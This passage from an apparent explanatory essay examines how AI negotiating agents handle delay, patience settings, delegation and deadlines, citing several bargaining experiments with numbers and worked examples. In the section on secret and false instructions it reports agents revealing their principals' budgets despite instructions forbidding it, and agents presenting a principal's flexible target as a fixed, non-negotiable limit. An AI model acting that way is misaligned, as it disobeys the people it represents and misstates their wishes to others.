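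Fu and colleagues found no significant difference in timing between the first two rows. But their measure counts a failed negotiation as a fourth stage, which obscures a difference in how often delayed negotiations failed. Among negotiations without immediate agreement, 11 of 15 between two people failed, compared with 5 of 38 between a person and GPT-5.4. All the human pairings came from only 26 people, so a few stubborn participants could account for the difference.

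People refused opening offers below 50 points about as often from GPT-5.4 (14.0 percent) as from another person (14.7 percent). In a third condition, the points an agent won might be paid out to another participant, and the refusal rate dropped to 2.4 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to punish a machine when a person would lose out, although the instructions never said outright that this could happen. An agent that bargains for a firm always represents someone, but a supplier may feel less sympathy for a large retailer than a student feels for another student.

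GPT-5.4 turned down 41 of 260 opening offers from people. In its counteroffers it proposed to keep about 42 points on average, which were worth only about 17 after the delay. In 40 of the 41 cases, its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it had just refused. By the definition used here, this is delay but not stalling, because the agent could not have expected better terms from its own proposal. People did the same in 29 of 33 refusals in the first two conditions. Economists usually interpret such refusals as punishment for unfairness. The model might be copying that behavior from human writing, or it might have failed to discount its counteroffer for the delay.

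### Taking the first proposal

Unlike these games, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lets buyers shop around. In this simulated market, built at Microsoft, customers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for one of the proposals they receive.

The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, but in one case GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal only 4.5 times as often as the third (60 percent versus 13.3 percent). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

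These ratios compare early proposals with late ones but don't show how much quality an agent would sacrifice for speed. In a companion test of search-result order, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical here too, taking the first proposal did the customer no harm, and a sensible person might have done the same. To measure the harm, an experimenter would need to make the later proposals better by known amounts and see how large the improvement must be before the agent waits for it.

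Another part of the study does show customers losing out. A purchase satisfied a customer only if it included every item and amenity the customer wanted. For an order that normally costs $10, the simulation valued a perfect match at $20, so a customer who paid $10 gained $10 if everything matched and lost $10 if, say, the outdoor seating was missing. When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

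Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list includes more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may arrive first and be accepted. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show that agents settle sooner than people would.

### How one buyer can do both

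Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found agents both stalling and settling too soon in a single experiment. Nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, bought and sold cars, electronics and houses in talks of up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyers' budgets ranged from 20 percent below wholesale to 20 percent above retail.

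Some buyers with small budgets kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its limit, until the rounds ran out. Zhu and colleagues call this a deadlock and found it mainly among weaker models, especially Qwen2.5-7B. At the smallest budget, no price could satisfy both sides, so the buyer should have left. A deadlock there destroyed no surplus and wasn't an impasse in the sense used here.

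Buyers with large budgets tended to accept as soon as the price fell within their limit, even though their instructions asked for the lowest possible price. Average discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller at the largest budgets than at the smallest. Part of that gap comes from the design, because a buyer with a small budget can't afford anything without a large discount. But the buyers with the largest budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they had to spend. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models avoided this mistake.

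A simple rule of accepting any price within the budget and otherwise asking for a lower one would produce both results. A buyer that follows this rule will haggle forever with a seller whose cost is above the budget and will hardly haggle at all when the budget is generous. It never estimates what another round is likely to bring. The rule fits the averages, but finding out whether the models reasoned this way would take a closer look at their transcripts.

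The setting also matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.45 rounds in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, about twice the benchmark, but in the simulated market it favored the first proposal, as every other model did. An agent with a single counterpart can make a counteroffer without any visible loss, while a customer's agent only has to pay to finish its task once it has a proposal that seems to fit. This difference between the tasks may explain the results better than a general patience or impatience in the model, although the two experiments also differed in their instructions and in what the parties could bargain over.

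An agent's side in a negotiation can matter more than its model. Zhu and colleagues found that average discounts varied by 14.9 percentage points across selling models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buying models when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Selling agents erred in both directions. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per sale but closed few sales, while GPT-3.5 closed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 made more money than either.

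### When another comparison creates value

Haggling with one supplier over the price alone can't make the surplus any larger, and the pump maker's week of stalling over valve housings made it smaller. A week spent asking a second foundry could increase the $40 surplus, because the second foundry might make the same housing for $50 instead of $60. Let q be the chance that it can, and suppose that otherwise it is no cheaper than the first. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, waiting for its reply raises the expected surplus for all the firms together when

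0.9(40 + 10q) > 40,

which means when q is above 44 percent. If the second foundry's agent replies within a minute, the discount almost disappears and even a small chance is enough. The same goes for fit. A restaurant customer who waits a few seconds for a proposal that includes the outdoor seating turns a $10 loss into a $10 gain.

The pump maker cares about its own price, so it calculates differently. Suppose it holds an open quote of $80 a housing, and another foundry's quote is equally likely to fall anywhere between $70 and $90. The new quote will be lower half the time, by $5 on average, so the expected saving is $2.50 a housing. If the pump maker already holds a quote of $74, the expected saving is only 40 cents. If each request costs the firm $1 a housing in staff time and delay, it should keep asking until it has a quote of about $76 or less.

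When the foundries have the same costs, that saving comes entirely out of a foundry's profit. Comparing quotes can still keep prices down, because a supplier that expects the fastest quote to win has little reason to quote a low price.

An agent can get most of the benefit of searching a market by considering only a few well-matched businesses. When Bansal and colleagues gave customers' agents only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. A firm could ask its agent to collect complete quotes from a few well-chosen suppliers before it pays anyone, and set a time limit on replies so that one slow supplier doesn't hold up the purchase.

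## How patient should a principal make its agent?

A pump maker that has finished comparing quotes still has to tell its agent how long to hold out for a better price. One way is to give the agent a discount factor. Liang and Xu point out that this number can represent either economic patience, which reflects what the principal actually loses by waiting, or prompted patience, which the principal can set as it likes in the agent's instructions.

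A person haggling on their own account bargains with their own patience. The pump maker could work out how much it loses from each round of waiting, which depends on how long the round takes, and put that figure in its agent's prompt. Liang and Xu call this matching. The pump maker might get a better price, though, by giving the agent a false figure.

### Why tied hands can help

Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to concede. A representative makes this easier, because its instructions may be hard to change or it may have a personal reason to stand firm, such as a bonus it earns only above a certain price. Economists call using a representative for this purpose strategic delegation.

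Suppose the foundry sends an agent that can't accept less than $95 a housing. The pump maker would normally expect to pay about $80, but it gains $5 by paying $95 and nothing without a deal. If it believes the limit is real, it should pay.

The foundry's limit works only if the pump maker knows about it and believes that the foundry can't or won't change it. The pump maker also has to learn of the limit before it commits its own agent to one. If its agent already has a fixed limit of $70, the talks fail and the firms lose the whole $40 surplus. Even a limit on one side is risky when the foundry doesn't know what the housing is worth to the pump maker, which would reject $95 if it had an alternative at $90.

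*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two sides that each try to commit to a demand. Each side's commitment comes from what it would lose by backing down, which depends on both sides' demands. Bargainers who know each other well agree at once, but the model also has equilibria with delay.

Secrecy removes most of the advantage. If the pump maker can't see the foundry's instructions to its agent, its offers can depend only on what it expects them to be. The foundry then can't win a better offer by changing them, so it does best to have its agent bargain as it would itself. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) showed that when contracts are secret, the Nash equilibria, which need not exclude empty threats, lead to the same outcomes with agents as without them.

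Later theorists found exceptions. Some of those outcomes rest on threats that a principal would not carry out, such as the foundry's threat to refuse less than $35 of the surplus. But an agent ordered to refuse $32 will do so, even though the foundry itself would have accepted. A secret mandate can therefore still have an effect, as long as the other side expects it.

### What the formula promises

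Patience can tie an agent's hands too, since a more patient agent can credibly refuse a poor offer. In Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, the first proposer gets (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2) of the surplus. Suppose that the pump maker proposes first, that both firms have an economic patience of 0.9, and that each agent's instructions are public and fixed. The outcome then depends on the discount factors in the prompts:

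| Pump maker's agent | Foundry's agent | Pump maker's share | Foundry's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | 47.4% | $78.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 91.7% | 8.3% | $63.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9.2% | 90.8% | $96.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% | 49.7% | $79.90 |

Each firm gets more with 0.99 than with 0.9, whatever the other does. If both the pump maker and the foundry exaggerate their patience, the price ends up only 95 cents higher than if neither had, because greater patience weakens the advantage of proposing first, and the firms together gain nothing.

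They may not stop at 0.99 either. When both discount factors are close to 1, the shares depend mainly on how far each is from 1. If the pump maker raises its agent's discount factor to 0.999 while the foundry's stays at 0.99, the pump maker gets 91 percent again. The foundry can answer with 0.9999, and so on. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) treat agent design in general as a game of this kind and show that its equilibria can be collectively harmful.

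In the table above, the exaggeration is harmless because the agents agree in the first round. It costs the principal money when something else causes delay, because the agent decides how long to wait based on its prompt, not on the principal's actual cost of waiting.

Private information is one such cause. In the earlier example, a seller faces a buyer who values an item at 10 or 4, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.5. If the chance of a high-value buyer is only 30 percent, the seller should ask 4 at once and earn 4. But if the prompt gives the seller's agent a discount factor of 0.9, the agent calculates that asking 7 first and 4 later is worth 4.62, and it tries the higher price. At the seller's true discount factor of 0.5, this plan earns only 3.5, and the two sides' combined expected surplus falls from 5.8 to 4.4.

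Stubbornness can waste much more. Take the war of attrition in which the foundry demands $84, the pump maker insists on $76, and each is truly inflexible with probability 5 percent. Both firms really lose value at a rate of 10 percent a week. Suppose a principal can give its agent a rate of 1 percent instead, and the other side knows it. Valued at the firms' real cost of waiting, the flexible bargainers can expect these gains per housing:

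| Which agents exaggerate | Pump maker's gain | Foundry's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $16 | $16 |
| Pump maker's only | about $23 | $16 |
| Both | about $6 | about $6 |

If only the pump maker's agent exaggerates, the foundry concedes at the start 93 percent of the time. If both agents exaggerate, they concede so slowly that the average deadlock lasts 25 weeks instead of 2.5, and the firms lose about 70 percent of the surplus.

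If the pump maker has already exaggerated its patience, the foundry shouldn't do the same, unlike in Rubinstein's model, because it would get $6 instead of $16. Each firm therefore wants to commit to its instructions first. The worst outcome is most likely when each firm writes its prompt without knowing the other's.

### What happened when the prompts changed

Liang and Xu tested how much prompted patience matters in their supply negotiations. They gave one side's agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They ran 540 new negotiations and combined them with the 2,160 from the main runs.

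The agents responded to patience in the direction theory predicts, but less strongly. In the main runs, buyers got 40.2 percent of the surplus when their discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, and 70.9 percent when the discount factors were reversed. In equilibrium, the buyer's share would have risen from about 13 percent to about 91 percent.

Prompted patience accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in the buyer's share. Liang and Xu call it the strongest single driver of how the agents divided the surplus because it accounts for 90 percent of the variation that their analysis explains, but the analysis explains only 15.4 percent of the total. The analysis also compares patience only with the level of demand, who proposed first and how capable the model was, and leaves out which company made the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the average buyer's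 share was 40 percent for OpenAI's models and 70 percent for Alibaba's, a gap about as large as the one patience produced.

To find the best setting, Liang and Xu calculated what a principal would actually have earned with an economic patience of 0.9 and with one of 0.7. They did this for 36 cases, one for each combination of the nine models, two levels of demand and two orders of play.

| Economic patience | Side | Cases in which matching was best | Models for which matching was best on average | Best setting for the other models |
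|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 20 of 36 | 4 of 9 | 0.7, or 0.4 for Qwen3-Max |
| 0.9 | Seller | 26 of 36 | 9 of 9 | None |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 13 of 36 | 4 of 9 | 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |
| 0.7 | Seller | 11 of 36 | 2 of 9 | 0.9 for seven |

The results for sellers fit a simple rule, which is to make the selling agent as patient as possible. A seller with an economic patience of 0.7 should usually exaggerate it to its agent, while a seller at 0.9 should tell the truth. But 0.9 was the highest setting that Liang and Xu tried, so a seller at 0.9 had no way to exaggerate. The formula predicts the same rule, and a test with 0.99 would show whether it holds above 0.9.

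Buyers don't fit this rule. When principals had an economic patience of 0.9, five of the nine models earned more as buyers when prompted to be less patient than their principals. With prompted patience set to 0.7, GPT-4o-mini gained $278 and GPT-5-mini $234. According to Liang and Xu, such gains came from more frequent agreement, better terms or shorter talks, depending on the model. It also mattered who made the first offer. When the seller did, buyers earned the most on average at 0.7, whether demand was high or low.

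Picking the best setting for each case would have raised a buyer's profit by about $75 on average at an economic patience of 0.9, and a seller's by $18. These figures are probably too high. Liang and Xu define the gain as the best result of the three minus the matched result, so it can't be negative, and with only 15 negotiations per setting in each case, some settings will have come out best by luck. If the settings made no difference, matching would still win about 12 of the 36 cases, close to the 13 and 11 in the lower half of the table. Using statistical tests, Liang and Xu rejected the hypothesis that profits were the same at all three settings, so the settings did make a difference overall, but the results are less reliable as a guide to which setting a particular model needs.

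The prompts also told each agent both discount factors. An agent with a setting of 0.7 therefore faced an opponent that had been told it was impatient, so the experiment can't separate the setting's effect on the agent from its effect on the opponent. Real firms rarely publish such figures. Because the other side's setting stayed at 0.9, nobody has yet tested what happens when both principals exaggerate. Liang and Xu leave that question to future work.

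A principal could also leave the discount factor out of its agent's prompt. When Liang and Xu removed it from the prompts in 540 negotiations, talks lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, but the surplus before discounting did not change significantly.

### Numbers or adjectives?

Most people who instruct an agent will write "be patient" rather than specify a discount factor such as 0.9. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) tried to work out how a model interprets such words. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now a very old model, haggled over an item. Each knew the other's price limit, and the seller made the first offer. Some prompts told both agents to be patient, and others told them that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, even on slightly worse terms.

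If both sides are equally patient, the first proposer's share in Rubinstein's model is 1/(1 + δ), so we can calculate the discount factor from the price. The seller got about 63 percent of the surplus when the agents were patient and 78 percent when they were busy, which implies discount factors of about 0.59 and 0.28. By this measure, an agent told to be patient still acted as though each round of waiting cut its gain by two fifths.

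These estimates depend on the assumption that the agents were playing Rubinstein's game. The seller might also have done well because its high opening price influenced the buyer. The busy prompt asked for concessions as well as speed, and it may have increased the buyer's willingness to concede more than the seller's. The order of the two estimates is believable, but a firm can't rely on a word in a prompt to produce a particular level of patience.

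The specific prices a principal gives its agent may also matter more than the tone it asks for. In Anthropic's office marketplace, sellers who asked their agents to bargain aggressively sold their items for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices they had given their agents.

### Secret, false and revisable instructions

A principal could tell its agent how patient it really is and have the agent claim to be more patient. The claim should persuade nobody, because every principal would like to seem patient and any agent can make the same claim, true or not. As with Cramton's silent buyer, only actual waiting would be convincing.

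Agents may also fail to keep their principal's information secret. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal* reports that some buyer agents in Zhu and colleagues' price negotiations told the seller their budget, although their instructions forbade it. A firm that gives its agent both a real limit and a bluff risks the agent disclosing the real limit.

Some agents bluff without being told to. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games with eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, three versions of Qwen, and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In some runs, both agents received their principals' wishes in writing and then acted alone. In others, one agent could consult its principal, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, and needed the principal's consent to close a deal.

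Agents presented a flexible wish as a fixed limit in 2.92 percent of runs without a principal to consult and 17.35 percent of runs with one. One principal called its figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but its agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. The tactic was almost unrelated to how much the agents earned.

By Schelling's argument, an agent that can ask for new instructions should find it harder to win concessions. But in Pan and colleagues' games, agents that could consult a principal earned 13.7 percent more on average. The consultations were private, though, so the other agent may not have known that the instructions could change. The gain disappeared when the principal gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", so it came from what principals told their agents. Agents with a principal also made more offers, 5.0 on average instead of 2.9. The payoffs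 depended only on the terms of the deal, so they don't show whether the better deals were worth the longer talks.

A limit still has some force when everyone knows the principal can revise it, as long as revising it takes time. Suppose both firms expect to settle at $80, but the pump maker gives its agent a ceiling that takes a week to raise. A ceiling of $78 works because the foundry would gain $18 by accepting that price now, which is worth as much to it as gaining $20 next week. With a ceiling of $70, the foundry would wait for the revision and both firms would lose a week. If the pump maker can edit the prompt in a minute, the foundry has no reason to accept any price much below $80. A prompt is therefore a poor way to commit to a limit, unless the firm's own procedures make the prompt slow to change.

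Apart from commitment, a principal can also benefit from not interfering because its agent makes better offers than it would. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played the chip-trading game from Qian and colleagues' study with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model could recommend moves, comment on the player's own proposals, or act on the player's behalf. Players liked recommendations best (44 percent, against 19 percent for letting the model act), but groups created significantly more surplus only when the model could act for them. The gain came from the model's proposals, which created more joint surplus than the players' own but were often changed or ignored when players had the choice.

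### Whose patience does the agent have?

So far the principal has calculated which instructions to give its agent. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had ordinary people write the instructions. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buying agent and one for a selling agent, and the agents then negotiated with other participants' agents over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide.

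Participants all had the same goal, since they earned a bonus in proportion to the surplus their two agents captured, and they could test their prompts as often as they liked before submitting them. Yet the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale themselves. If the agents had simply pursued the goal they were given, the results should have differed only through the randomness of the model. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 16.9 percent of the variation, and the wording of their prompts, converted into numbers for the analysis, explained 63 percent.

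*Agentic Interactions* also reports that the gender and personality of the people who wrote the prompts predicted the results, although the agents knew nothing about them. Sometimes the effect was the opposite of that seen in negotiations between people. Some people were better at getting an agent to pursue their goal, a skill the researchers call machine fluency. Using a better model made little difference.

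The experiment did not measure patience separately, and its stakes were personal bonuses of a few dollars, not a firm's procurement budget. Still, it suggests that if ten of the pump maker's buyers each write their own instructions, the firm will have ten different policies on when to hold out, even though a stopped assembly line costs it the same in every case. The firm could avoid this by estimating its weekly cost of delay once and giving all ten agents that figure. If it then wants some agents to exaggerate, it can compare their earnings with those of the others, using the true cost of delay for both groups.

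## Do deadlines and waiting costs speed up agreement?

A discount factor in a prompt helps only if the agent acts on it. A firm or the platform where agents trade can also change the rules by setting a time limit or charging for each round. Both penalize delay, but a time limit can also give a bargainer a reason to wait until the last moment.

### Why deals come just before the deadline

Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) report in *Bargaining under a deadline* that in one sample of civil lawsuits, 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker studied the same pattern in laboratory bargaining in 1988 and called it the deadline effect. Time limits capped the delay, but many deals came very near the limit under a wide range of conditions, even when other results of the bargaining changed. *Reaching Consensus Under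 a Deadline* (2019) cites the 1988 experiments as evidence that complete information does little to speed up agreement, so people were probably not using the time mainly to learn about each other.

Gneezy and colleagues designed a game to find out whether people wait on purpose. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either raise the offer or end the game, which leaves both with nothing. Without a time limit, a selfish responder should keep refusing until it is offered 24 tokens, because the proposer would always rather raise its offer than end up with nothing. With a time limit, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token.

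| Time limit | Responder's average share of 25 tokens | Games that ended in a deal | Timing of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.34 | 87% | 42% in the first 40 seconds |
| Three minutes | 11.48 | 80% | 76% in the last 20 seconds |
| One minute | 10.52 | 78% | 88% in the last 10 seconds |

On average, deals came later with a three-minute limit than with no limit. The proposers caused the delay by stalling, since responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final offer. Stalling benefited the proposers, but they got only 58 percent of the tokens under the one-minute limit, when theory predicts nearly all of them. The limits also reduced the number of deals. Under the one-minute limit, many of the failures happened because time ran out.

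### When the deadline is uncertain

*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) adds an uncertain deadline to Abreu and Gul's war of attrition. In the earlier example, the foundry demands $84 a housing, the pump maker insists on $76, and each is truly inflexible with probability 5 percent. This time, the pump maker's own customer will cancel its order at some point in the tenth week, leaving the two firms with no deal to make. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that waiting costs nothing before then.

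In the first nine weeks, neither firm has a reason to concede, because it can get the same $16 by conceding later. In the tenth week, every hour of waiting risks losing that $16. The risk per hour grows as the week goes on, so flexible firms concede at an increasing rate. If the cancellation is equally likely to come at any moment of that week, then in about a fifth of negotiations it comes before either firm has conceded.

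The firms lose about as much as in the earlier version of this example, but the loss now comes entirely from impasses, whereas before it came almost entirely from late deals.

The two firms in this example are evenly matched. When one firm is in a weaker position, it sometimes concedes at the start, so Fanning and Wolitzky expect deals to cluster at the beginning and near the deadline, with few in between.

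A deadline can also cancel the advantage of patience. As inflexible bargainers become very rare, talks last until close to the deadline, when the danger of losing the deal outweighs any ordinary cost of waiting. Fanning shows that if inflexible bargainers make fixed demands, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. For the valve housings, that means a price of $80 however patient either firm is. A principal would then gain little by exaggerating its agent's patience. Patience matters again if inflexible bargainers can change their demands over time.

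Even an exact deadline can create this kind of uncertainty if the parties don't know how long a deal will take to complete. *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"* (Fanning, 2016) gives the example of the midnight deadline for player transfers in professional sports, where two teams can agree in time but fail to finish the paperwork. Similarly, two AI agents might settle on a price at 11:58 and still lose the deal if a manager doesn't sign it by midnight.

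Upcoming news can also delay agreement. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a later model by Fanning in which, on a certain date such as an election day, the parties will learn how much further delay would cost them. Each holds out until then, hoping the other side will turn out to have the higher cost.

### Agents that don't act on the time

A deadline can speed up agreement only if agents notice it approaching. In hiring negotiations run by Sehgal and colleagues, GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents reached a deal in 32 percent of negotiations when they were given a countdown at every turn, but in only 4 percent when they were told the time limit only at the start. The countdown helped more with longer time limits. It raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 0 to 8 percent with a limit of 240 seconds, from 1 to 33 percent with 300, and from 11 to 56 percent with 360. After adjusting for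 the time limit and the value of the offer, the odds that an agent accepted were more than six times as high with a countdown.

When Sehgal and colleagues stopped counting speaking time against the limit, the talks went much faster, so the researchers shortened the limits. With a 30-second limit, agents closed 1 percent of deals without a countdown and 84 percent with one. With limits of two minutes or more, they closed nearly all deals either way.

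They also tested other models, some with different reasoning settings, under the original limits:

| Model | Deals, limit stated once | Deals, with countdown | Messages per negotiation, limit stated once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 |
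| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, maximum reasoning | 0% | 1.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0% | 3.0% | 1.9 |

The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten rows. The bottom six configurations closed so few deals under either condition that they provide little evidence about how well the models track time (a floor effect). Sehgal and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was poor at this negotiation, but all six configurations may have had too few turns to reach a deal, however well they could negotiate. They averaged fewer than four messages per negotiation because they either reasoned for a long time or wrote long messages. GPT-5.1 used 216 words per message, which took almost a minute and a half of simulated speech.

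A second hiring scenario had the same problem. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals there without a countdown and at most 5 percent with one.

### Do agents need a clock or a push?

In another test, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a message, repeated at every turn, that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed even more deals with this message than with the countdown, although the message didn't include how much time was left. Lacking a clock was therefore only part of the model's problem, and it often failed to accept an offer even when it had the remaining time.

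The experiment gave the urgent sentence to both agents, so it did not test what happens when only one receives it. A principal that gave the sentence only to its own agent might close more deals but on worse terms.

Sehgal and colleagues then tried two more variations with three of the models. One repeated the total time limit at every turn without saying how much was left. The other told agents to count the words exchanged so far, convert them into seconds, and estimate the remaining time before acting. The table shows the change in the share of deals, in percentage points, compared with stating the limit once. The countdown has two figures because the researchers reran it alongside each variation.

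| Model | Total limit repeated | Told to track time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +12 | +28, +27 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 | +34 | +21, +22 |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 | −2 | +9, +19 |

Tracking time worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest but did not help GPT-5-mini. Without the charge for speaking time, tracking time hurt GPT-5-mini, which closed 21 to 60 percent of deals when told to do it and 95 to 98 percent when not. The extra reasoning may have used up time, but Sehgal and colleagues don't know why the models differ. A firm would have to test these instructions on the model it plans to use, and again after an update. All of these models are now old, and the experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people told the limit only once would do better.

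### Why a missed deadline need not be stalling

GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 99 percent of negotiations when limited to five turns. Under the time limits, its negotiations mostly failed, even though they averaged almost seven messages. The last offers were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, compared with 9,000 for walking away. The agents apparently had good deals available and enough turns to accept one.

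An agent that refuses an offer with ten seconds left may believe it has two minutes. Wittbrodt (2025), in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, shows that an "absentminded" bargainer, one who can't tell how much time has passed, can sensibly refuse even the last offer. Suppose waiting costs nothing and the foundry can make up to two offers, each at either $90, which leaves the pump maker $10 of the surplus, or $80, which splits the surplus evenly. If the pump maker's agent knew which offer was the last, the foundry would ask $90 and the agent would accept.

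If the agent can't tell the first offer from the last, it has a reason to refuse $90, because a better offer might follow. In one equilibrium, it accepts $90 only two thirds of the time. The foundry asks $90 first and, if the agent refuses, drops to $80 in 40 percent of cases. One negotiation in 15 ends without a deal. The pump maker's expected gain still rises from $10 to $10.67, because the foundry sometimes makes a fair final offer to save the deal. The foundry's expected gain falls by $3.33.

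Wittbrodt has in mind organizations whose staff change during a negotiation, such as a prosecutor's office that sends a different lawyer to each meeting. A firm that passes a negotiation to a new copy of its agent without the earlier messages would be in a similar position. Sehgal and colleagues' agents could reread the whole conversation and could have estimated the time from its length, but unless they did, they faced the same uncertainty.

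The agents may still have been stalling when they refused some offers, and missed the deadline because they misjudged how much time was left. Other refusals may have been part of a search for a deal that suited both sides, since they had seven terms to settle and didn't know each other's priorities. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could ask each agent, whenever it refuses an offer, how much time it thinks is left and what it expects to gain by continuing.

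### What happened when waiting cost more

Liang and Xu ran supply negotiations that show how agents respond when each round of waiting costs more. Delay cost nothing in the first row of the table.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Average rounds | Surplus after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.02 | 94.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 74.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 63.8% |
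| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 65.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 61.2% |

Agents settled sooner when waiting cost more, but not soon enough to offset the higher cost. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.4 shortened the talks by about three quarters of a round. A buyer that agreed after the average number of rounds would have lost about 22 percent of its profit to delay at a discount factor of 0.9 and 78 percent at 0.4.

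Removing the discounting affected some models much more than others. Gemini-2.5-Flash went from 2.77 rounds to 4.62 and GPT-5.2 from 3.60 to 4.70, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max barely changed. Liang and Xu conclude that the discount factor works mainly as a cue about how quickly to bargain. The agents may have responded to the mention of patience, much as Sehgal and colleagues' agents responded to the urgent sentence, without calculating how much another round would reduce their payoff. The experiment can't show whether the agents responded to the wording or calculated the loss, because the new prompts left out the discount factors, the formula that used them and every other reference to time pressure.

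Even when waiting was free, the agents agreed after about four rounds on average, well before the ten-round limit. In theory, the side due to make the tenth offer could have waited for that turn and demanded most of the surplus. On average, the agents showed no sign of the deadline effect that Gneezy and colleagues found in people.

### Comparing the remedies

Liang and Xu recommend that firms cap the number of rounds, send stalled negotiations to a human and use final-offer procedures for urgent contracts, but they did not test any of these measures.

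A round cap is easy to enforce, but it can give an advantage to whoever makes the last offer. Suppose the pump maker and the foundry take turns, the pump maker goes first, and each knows the other's reservation value. Backward induction then gives these prices:

| Cap on rounds | Who makes the last offer | Price if each round takes a week | Price if rounds take seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Foundry | $96.00 | about $100 |
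| 3 | Pump maker | $63.60 | about $60 |
| 10 | Foundry | $86.29 | about $100 |
| 11 | Pump maker | $72.34 | about $60 |
| None | Nobody | $78.95 | about $80 |

The firms agree in the first round in every case, so the cap saves no time and only changes the price. When rounds take seconds, raising the cap from ten to eleven transfers almost the entire surplus from the foundry to the pump maker. People would probably exploit only part of this advantage, as the proposers in Gneezy and colleagues' game did. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol might exploit it fully, since they took nearly all the value as buyers with the final offer in Yao and colleagues' hold-up games.

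A platform could remove the advantage by ending talks at random, for example with a 10% chance after each refusal. This has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9 with no cap, so the price returns to $78.95. But agents that talked for 3.39 rounds, as Liang and Xu's did at that discount factor, would lose roughly a fifth of their deals.

A per-round fee gives neither side the final offer, but an equal fee can still favor one side. Suppose the foundry insists on $90 and the pump maker on $70, so each can gain $20 a housing by outlasting the other. For every week without a deal, the platform charges each firm $1 a housing, or $1,000 for the whole order. The foundry can afford only three weeks of fees, the pump maker can afford thirty, and both know this. In the third week, the pump maker would pay another $1 a housing to gain $20, because the foundry is about to run out of money. The foundry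 would therefore waste its third payment, and by the same reasoning its second and first. It accepts $70 on the first day, and neither firm pays the fee.

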